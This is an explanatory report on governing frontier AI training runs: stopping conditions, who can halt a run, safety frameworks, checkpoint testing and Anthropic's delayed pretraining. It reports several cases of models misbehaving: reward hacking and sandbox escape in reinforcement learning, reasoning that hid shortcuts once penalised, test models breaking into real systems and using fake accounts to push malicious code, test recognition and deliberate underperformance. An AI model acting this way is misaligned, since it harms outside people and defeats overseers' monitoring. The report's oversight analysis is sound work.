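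Making trials independent and realistic is harder than finding the computing power to run them. At 10,000 tokens per trial, 600,000 trials of a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.01% of a run of 10^25. If the testers reach that number by writing 300 situations and rewording each one 2,000 times, they may have only 300 independent trials, and a weakness that appears only in situations nobody thought of will never come up. Even with no failures, 300 independent trials can only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. The biggest problem is that the model does not exist before the run, so any trials have to use an earlier or smaller one.

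Most of the confidence must therefore come from an argument about how a catastrophe could happen and from safeguards that block it. Suppose a run is forecast to have a 1 in 10 chance of producing a model capable of catastrophe. If it does, the model has a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen or escaping despite security, and a theft or escape has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 1 in 200,000. Security testers might support the 1 in 100 figure with 300 independent break-in attempts, which is laborious but conceivable. The other two figures rest mainly on forecasting and judgement.

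Dividing the risk like this works only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. A model capable of catastrophe may be dangerous because it is good at breaking into computers, and that skill would also help it escape. If the chance of escape is then 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, the total risk becomes 1 in 4,000, fifty times the tolerance. Stronger security that cut the chance of theft or escape to 1 in 1,000 would reduce the total to 1 in 2 million, a larger reduction than any realistic number of extra tests would achieve.

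The equal split among 20 runs is a starting point. If 19 routine runs can each stay below a risk of 1 in 2 million, the remaining run may carry a risk of about 1 in 11,000. If five developers each set a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public bears a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year. A company has no reason to account for the risks its rivals create, so a government would have to set the total.

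Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of frontier risk management into three classes: questions without scientific consensus, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and failures to do what experts already agree on. The lack of scientific consensus matters most for a decision before a run, because better administration cannot produce a reliable forecast. Conflicts with existing standards arise partly because most AI standards predate general-purpose models. Standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include opportunities, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 counts only the probability and severity of harm. Under the broader definition, a company could list a missed product launch in the same risk register as the theft of a model.

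The uneven use of published model documentation looks more like a failure to act on what experts know. A regulator could correct it fairly soon. The review proposes no solutions, and it leaves out reporting, consultation and monitoring, which an outside overseer would depend on most.

### What a safety case for a run would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. When a developer makes a safety case for releasing a model, it has the finished model, test results and a plan for who will use the model and how. Before a training run, the developer has to argue that the run is acceptably safe while its result is still uncertain.

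The developer therefore needs evidence to justify the upper end of the capability forecast and to show that security will be good enough for a model at that level from the first checkpoint onward. Reinforcement learning environments must be sealed well enough to contain such a model. Tests must be frequent enough to catch unexpected gains in capability, and the developer should state in its case how much more capable the model could become between tests.

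The stopping conditions need to be specific enough that two people looking at the same results would agree on whether they have been met. In the example above, where the predicted loss was 2.11, the developer might commit to pause if the loss falls below 2.07, if a checkpoint completes more than 20 percent of the 50-step attacks, if a scheduled test is more than three days late, or if there is a break-in at the company. Whoever decides on the run, the conditions should be in writing before it starts, when little money would be lost by stopping. The last checkpoint will still exist after a run stops, so the case has to identify who will guard or delete it. Finishing the run safely does not justify using the model, and internal use needs its own assessment.

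Westover argues against relying on safety cases to set the pace of AI development. The proposals he criticises would stop a company only if auditors found its safety case for deployment unconvincing. That check ignores theft and may come too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A safety case for each training run would partly answer this objection, because it covers theft and comes before training. Keeping safeguards one test ahead of the model, as in the example of the 36 percent success rate, is a way to act early.

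Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and he expects the result to be a stamp of approval for dangerous work. Requiring the case before the run makes this problem worse, since there is less evidence to judge. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on pretraining loss would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it involves a concrete number.

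Lifland shares these doubts about risk assessment but still wants the government to be able to block runs, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work for the public. Because the science is so weak, a regulator would do better to treat a safety case as a set of commitments it can inspect than as proof that the run is safe. An inspector can check whether the weights are encrypted and whether the tests were run on schedule, even if nobody can verify a risk of 1 in 200,000.

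### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision.

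*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and other safety work. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause affected who could use models Anthropic had already trained, while the delay concerned whether to start training a new one.

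The delay follows the logic of an assessment before a run. The company judged its safeguards inadequate for the model it expected to build, and it postponed the run instead of promising to catch up during training. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That estimate is a fair measure of how much the delay slows progress, but the stated purpose was to prepare, and its success at that depends on how much harder the weights are to steal in January than they were in November.

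Outsiders had little means of checking whether the pause was real. One LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on their later training. Another, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. RogerDearnaley pointed to the reassigned researchers as a real sacrifice. The last two points are reasons to believe the announcement, but they do not let anyone verify it. The condition for starting in January was that the company itself be satisfied, which an outsider cannot test.

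The public also learned of the planned November start only on the last day of November, after Anthropic had abandoned that date. If the company had filed a notice in October listing the start date, the chips it had reserved and the security it considered necessary, officials could have compared the delay with the original plan and asked in January which security requirements Anthropic had met. Anthropic had begun that autumn to admit evaluators with employee-like access. They could make the same comparison from internal schedules if the company let them see the schedules and report their findings.

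## Deciding who inside the company can stop a run

A stopping condition written before a training run has no effect unless someone has the authority to enforce it during the run. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators divide the authority to stop an activity among several roles, so that the people who want it to go ahead are not the only ones judging its danger.

The risk owner is the manager or team in charge of an activity and is accountable for its dangers. For a training run, the owner would usually be the head of the team doing the training. A separate risk function checks the owner's assessment and objects where it disagrees. An executive risk officer leads this function and should be able to reach the board without going through the owner. A risk committee of senior managers settles disputes between the owner and the officer. Internal auditors stay out of these decisions and check afterwards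 whether people followed the rules and whether the safeguards worked. The board oversees all of them and can overrule the chief executive.

In practice the roles can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models and also oversees compliance with the company's safety policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether this officer makes the risk decisions or challenges them, and an officer who does both would be reviewing their own decisions.

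### The path of one bad test result

Suppose that on day 12 of a 29-day run, an engineer tests a checkpoint and finds that it completes 26 percent of the 50-step network attacks described earlier, above the 20 percent at which the company had promised to pause. The engineer tells the team lead, who tells the risk owner, who tells the risk function. Its staff brief the risk officer, who goes to the chief executive, who can halt the run.

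A warning can fail at any stage between the engineers who first see a problem and the chief executive. The engineers may not recognise what they have seen. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised network traffic that AI agents were producing during training and tests, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The team lead may decide that the test is broken and ask for a repeat. The risk owner, who has a deadline, may report a result "slightly above forecast" without giving the number. The risk function may be unable to check that description because it has no access to the logs. The chief executive may hear the full story and still let the run continue.

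If each of the five handovers preserves the warning 90 percent of the time, the warning reaches the chief executive in 59 percent of cases. If each handover takes two days, the warning arrives on day 22, when three-quarters of the run is over. Shortening the chain helps more than making each handover more reliable. Five handovers at 95 percent would get the warning through in 77 percent of cases, while two at 90 percent would get it through in 81 percent.

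The shortest chain of command lets an engineer stop the run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff could ask a single designated contact to halt training immediately. The contact would not interact with the model, which might have become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping. The staff member would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the project's board would have the final say.

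A disgruntled employee or a spy could abuse the power to stop a run. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not order one, but thinks immediate authority is more cautious as long as nobody can rule out a very fast loss of control. The low cost of false alarms also favours immediate authority. A one-hour halt on 10,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, costs $20,000, about 0.14 percent of the chip bill for the whole run.

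Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power. Anyone on the line can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. A confidential reporting channel gives employees much less power, since a 29-day training run could finish before the company finishes investigating a report. At Anthropic, for example, staff can report breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly summary and prompt notice of any serious safety problem the company confirms.

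### What 12 companies have put in writing

Few companies have published arrangements that would reliably pass on such a warning. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The team derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary account. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less than firm commitments.

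The median company scored 18 percent overall and 20 percent for risk governance, which covers who decides, who objects and who checks. Governance scores ranged from 7 percent for Cohere to 49 percent for Anthropic. The table gives the results for individual roles.

| Role | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owner | Microsoft, 75% | 7 of 12 at 10% or lower |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | median 0% |
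| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | median 0% |
| Function that challenges management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 7 of 12 at 10% or lower |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 7 of 12 at 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 9 of 12 at 10% or lower |

Companies did much better at describing how they reach a decision. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 percent for their procedures for approving the development and release of models, but most of them included no one with the standing to contest the decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can decide without the group, though the board can reverse their decisions.

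A company that copied the best provisions found among the 12 would score 75 percent for governance, but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet, whereas other industries have long used risk committees and auditors. If so, companies could fix their governance well before anyone can reliably forecast what a training run will produce.

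These scores measure documents, which may differ from practice in either direction. A company with a strong risk team and a thin document would score badly, while another could score well by describing a committee that never meets. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a published account of a model and its tests. The researchers checked whether a company described a process but did not judge its quality. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also contributed to the framework of G42, one of the companies assessed. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they scored.

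The low scores are stronger evidence of poor accountability than of poor practice. If a company has never said who can halt a run, an outsider cannot tell afterwards who should have halted it.

### Named people, two keys and a binding board

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who inside the company can say no, who is accountable for saying yes, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer would count only if it included a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and either a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation or an admission that it has never used or tested one.

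Each important decision would also have a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it beforehand, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision and what happened next. This would include the chief executive's dismissal of the engineer's warning on day 22, if that happened. The public would see a summary, while the challenger's name would stay with an independent supervisor so that a junior employee could object safely. The authors consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of runs halted, because frequent halts can reflect either vigilance or poor preparation.

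One proposal for decisions that nobody can undo is to borrow a rule from the control of nuclear weapons, under which two officers must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. Under the proposal, two people would have to approve letting a system run when it acts faster than people can respond. In a training run, a company could extend the rule to connecting a powerful model to the internet or sending its weights to another site, so that either person could block the step by refusing.

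Requiring two people to agree adds little if one depends on the other. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development may follow. But the officer is a member of staff, and the published procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

The evidence for these proposals is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervisors, but concede that these do not show the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. One of the paper's examples also shows that powers can go unused. Switzerland's financial supervisor had broad authority over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but never took the strongest step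 before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give the final decision to a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project's staff would have to present a safety case before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use and before giving the model any important new access. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. If approval required six votes on a board of nine, any four members could stop a run. Qualified members might be hard to find, since a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

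A company could adopt the same voting rule immediately, but it could also repeal the rule if a rival pulled ahead. The government project, by contrast, would have a board established by law and no domestic competitors.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The main reason it gave was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

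In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not call the risk low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and the company thought one developer might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

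Anthropic's old pledge to pause was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They also report Anthropic's argument that the pledge discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. Even so, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk will draw less public scrutiny than breaking a promise to pause would have.

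Anthropic gave up its duty to stop, but in April it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can contain catastrophic risk and it cannot yet do the same. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. This is a useful check, because a company under pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything.

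One board member defended the new flexibility as better than tying the company "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens. Rosenbacke and colleagues include him among their fifty safeguards for that reason.

In November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, the Center for AI Safety and others signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories say the company warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Some of them run other AI companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories range from Nobel and Turing prize winners to Beff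 Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

Anthropic weakened its pledge and published its reasons the same day. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies gave less explanation for their changes. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its commitments.

The earlier example of five developers with equal risks, whose combined risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 2,000 a year, illustrates the argument from competition. If one stops, the total falls to 1 in 2,500. If its customers and researchers then move to a rival and double that rival's risk, the total returns to 1 in 2,000, so stopping has not reduced it. The conclusion depends on how much work would move, and Anthropic's published reasons include no estimate of that. Withdrawing a pledge also has a drawback.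 According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a further reason to loosen its own.

Competition is also a much better argument against long pauses than short ones. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, though its rivals had not promised to do the same. It might not have stayed at the frontier if it had waited a year. But an engineer's one-hour halt costs $20,000, and a risk officer or an internal auditor costs a salary. Competition cannot explain why most of the 12 companies documented neither role.

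For longer stops, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract whose limits on training would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also depends on what others do, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single secretive rival could keep it from ever taking effect.

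## Watching a run and testing the model while it trains

A person with the authority to stop a run needs to know what is happening in it. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to develop a model further only if the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that each company explain before a run how it will monitor progress, because even good forecasts of capability can be wrong. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 9 of 12 companies' policies covered the timing of tests and 8 gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy was one of the eight, but the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause two months later.

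In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which detects them or creates incentives to avoid them later. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if it is connected to some means of control. During a training run, this means deciding in advance what staff will do about each signal.

| Signal | Result | Response |
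|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Within the forecast range | Continue |
| | Below the forecast range | Test the latest checkpoint early |
| Tests of a checkpoint | Close to the agreed limit | Pause or slow down, and test further |
| | Above the limit | Stop |
| Behaviour in reinforcement learning | Cheating on one kind of task | Remove and repair that task |
| | The same habit on unrelated tasks | Roll back to an earlier checkpoint |
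| Written reasoning | Plans to cheat or to reach outside systems | Cut off the tools and have a person review the attempt |
| Access to the weights | An unexplained copy | Restrict access and investigate |
| | Confirmed theft | Stop and notify the government |

Monitoring the loss takes no extra computation because the training software already calculates it, but a single dangerous skill can develop without showing up in the loss. Testing a checkpoint takes more work. A model partway through pretraining can only continue a text, so testers have to give it a short course of further training and connect it to software tools before it can attempt a task. If they skip these steps, they will underestimate what the model can do.

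Rolling back means discarding recent training and resuming from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in February 2026. During reinforcement learning, its Mythos Preview model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks before resuming. Three days on the 10,000 chips in the earlier examples would cost about $1.4 million.

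### When to test

In a 120-day run at constant speed, a developer might test the model after each fourfold increase in compute. If the last test falls on day 120, the two before it fall on days 30 and 7.5. The developer then does no testing for the 90 days between the last two tests, which is three-quarters of the run.

One reason to space tests by multiples of compute is that, in the formula of Ho and colleagues, every fourfold increase adds about the same amount of capability. But that amount is large, equal by their estimates to what better algorithms add to frontier models in about nine months. The formula describes finished models, so it is only a rough guide to checkpoints.

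Testing after every doubling of compute would still leave the last 60 days uncovered. To cut that gap to 20 days, the developer would have to test after every 20 percent increase. That would take 16 tests from day 8 onwards, nine of them in the first 40 days, when the model is weakest. Testing every 20 days would keep to the same maximum gap with only six tests.

Fixed dates are also easy to audit, because an inspector can see when a test is late. But a developer can fit more training between tests by adding chips. If the number of chips doubles on day 60, each later 20-day interval contains as much training as 40 days did before. A rule could guard against this by requiring a test after 20 days or a set amount of compute, whichever comes first.

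A developer might also use event-based triggers to test early, for example if the loss falls below its forecast range, a quick daily test shows a jump, or the model gains access to a new kind of tool. These triggers catch surprises between scheduled tests, but only if the surprises affect something the developer is monitoring, so they work better as additions to fixed dates than as replacements.

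The start of reinforcement learning should always trigger a test. If this stage adds 25 percent to a run's compute, it will never set off a test that requires compute to quadruple, or even double. Yet it can make a model much more capable, as it did with OpenAI's o1.

Results also take time. If a full set of tests takes ten days, the results for the day-100 checkpoint arrive on day 110, when a stronger model exists. Even small improvements in that time can matter, as in the earlier example of a 50-step network attack, where doing slightly better on each step raised the overall success rate from 8 to 36 percent. A developer that keeps training during the tests should therefore set the stopping limit well below the level it considers dangerous.

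### What testing costs

Lawmakers could require developers to reserve a fixed share of each run's compute for testing. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 120 days needs about 24,000 of the chips assumed earlier and costs $139 million. A 1 percent share would be 10^24 FLOP and cost $1.4 million. If the tests used the same chips as the training, the run would take a little over a day longer. A 5 percent share would cost $7 million and add six days.

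With one percent of the training run's computing power, a model with 100 billion active parameters could make 500,000 attempts at long tasks, each using 10 million tokens, or about 83,000 on each of six test dates. The real number would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training. Even so, a developer would run out of skilled testers and realistic tasks long before it ran out of computing power.

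For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the same 1 percent comes to only $139,000. A fixed share ties the testing budget to the size of the run, so the harmless video model described earlier would get ten times as much as the smaller model that breaks into software. The developer could also spend the required amount on repeating easy tests. Requirements for staff and time, along with a minimum budget for any model with signs of dangerous ability, would fit the risk better. Belfield suggests that companies disclose which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, what resources they will have and how many weeks the testing will last.

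### Protecting the checkpoints

Testing and rolling back both depend on saved checkpoints, and anyone who steals one has a working model. A developer that saves the weights every six hours will have 480 copies by day 120. It could keep one for each of the six tests and all those from the last week, about 34 in total, and delete the rest. But if it deletes too many, it may be unable to return to a point before the model developed an unwanted behavior.

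Checkpoints are large, which makes them easier to protect from theft. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabyte a second, a thief could copy it out in 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying takes 22 hours, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice and stop it.

METR found commitments to protect the weights in 11 of the 12 policies. From April 2026, Anthropic took steps that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer. In November the company nevertheless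 postponed its next pretraining run, largely to improve security further.

Blocking outbound traffic also guards against the model itself escaping. Anthropic now counts escape by one of its own models, along with theft by outsiders, among the dangers its security must handle. A detailed public account of security would help attackers, which makes an overseer's job harder. Belfield proposes that the company state publicly whether its security meets its commitments and give the details only to its government.

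### Monitoring reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model practises in environments, each with a task, some tools and a way to score attempts. A badly built environment may give a high score to an attempt that only appears to succeed, such as a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Researchers call this reward hacking. It matters to an overseer because the model may go on to do the same in other work.

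Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed computing environment around it), attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly.

The effect may be weaker elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to reproduce earlier Anthropic experiments of this kind. The models repeatedly learned to cheat, but they showed severe misbehaviour on only some of the tests. Cheating in training is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model has become dangerous.

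By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its automated reviews and human staff could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the system and required staff to recertify each repaired environment before use. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its training mix for faults including reward hacking and broken tasks. Some faulty environments had remained in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Manheim and Homewood warn about this kind of arrangement, in which a person formally approves each decision but the process leaves them little room for judgement.

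After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect attempts to escape them. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found in mid-2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it now does so for its strongest models.

### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of cheating. This makes the reasoning one of the most useful signals in a run, but it is easy to spoil, as a case in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows.

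In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often words related to cheating appeared, fell by 61 percent during training. But signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Of the shortcuts the model took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

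Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, 11 of them with no sign in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, and the number invisible in its reasoning would have roughly quadrupled to about 46. A manager who counted suspicious words would nevertheless report that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

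The model's written reasoning had been a useful indicator because nothing in training depended on it. Once the penalty applied to that reasoning, the model could improve its score by changing what it wrote instead of how it behaved. Anyone who manages by an indicator faces the same risk. If a regulator fined companies for every shortcut their monitors reported, the companies' cheapest response would be to make the monitors less sensitive. It is safer to use the written reasoning only for observation, not for scoring, and to compare it regularly with a second measure, such as a human check of a random sample of solutions.

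Keeping the indicator clean is difficult. Anthropic discovered that it, too, had trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs because of several configuration errors. The reproduction with open models showed that a common penalty, which keeps a model's output close to that of an earlier version, can distort the reasoning even though it isn't aimed at it. Models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly.

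New designs could also leave overseers with less written reasoning to read. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Overseers who rely on written reasoning should therefore ask before each run how much of the model's thinking will be written out.

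### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a dangerous model is itself hazardous. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The testers told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

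In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so the danger arose well before the model was finished.

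Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. One outside partner had built all four tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that neither company knew about the open connection. The testers had also set no limits on where the model could look for the data. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests ended.

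The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Developers run these tests so many times that even rare failures are likely to occur. If 1 run in 1,000 had an open internet connection, 141,006 runs would include about 141 such failures. A second, independent safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce that number to one or two.

Anthropic's new rules for partners add such layers. Before each test, someone must verify that the environment has no internet access. Partners should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that cannot finish a task may look for another way to do it. The instructions must list the systems that are off limits, and a monitor must end the exercise if the model crosses those limits. Most of these precautions are ordinary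 good practice for hazardous work, and a company could include them in the risk assessment for a run.

Better management would not have removed the fault in the models. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards this belief. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

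Finding the incidents was also slow. The first search missed the January case, which staff discovered only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Audits of the models before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts what a model will do elsewhere only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10 percent of real situations and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1 percent of tests it does recognise. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see harmful actions in 1.9 percent of trials, less than a fifth of the true rate. Running more trials of the same kind would reduce random error but would not correct this underestimate.

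The error can also go the other way, since a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing there is real. Anthropic faced this problem when it recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The result could mean that they would behave well in a real system, or that they would wrongly conclude a real system was simulated and make the same mistake.

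The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models did better when tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test.

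The same doubt applies to good test results generally. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An overseer would want to know how often those models realised they were being tested.

Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. In the earlier example, where the limit was 20 percent, a checkpoint able to complete 30 percent of the 50-step attacks would pass if it deliberately completed only 15 percent. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

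Testers can partly correct for a model recognizing that it is being tested. They can build tests from records of real work, vary the clues that reveal a simulation, and look inside the model for signs that its stated beliefs differ from its internal state. Anthropic used methods like these on the Mythos 5 transcript. It found, for example, that the model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. The internal evidence of a mismatch was weak.

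A bad test result should therefore count for more than a good one in decisions made during a run. If a checkpoint attacks an outside system in a test, this shows that it can and sometimes will do so, whether or not it detected the test. A clean result supports continuing only to the extent that testers can show the model did not detect the test. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, based its judgement of low risk mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and that basis weakens as checkpoints become more capable.

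## Deciding when a new model may help build the next one

When a training run ends, the company has to decide who may use the new model and for what. Its staff may ask the model to write training code, run experiments or score a later model's attempts at tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. OpenAI says its researchers use Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments.

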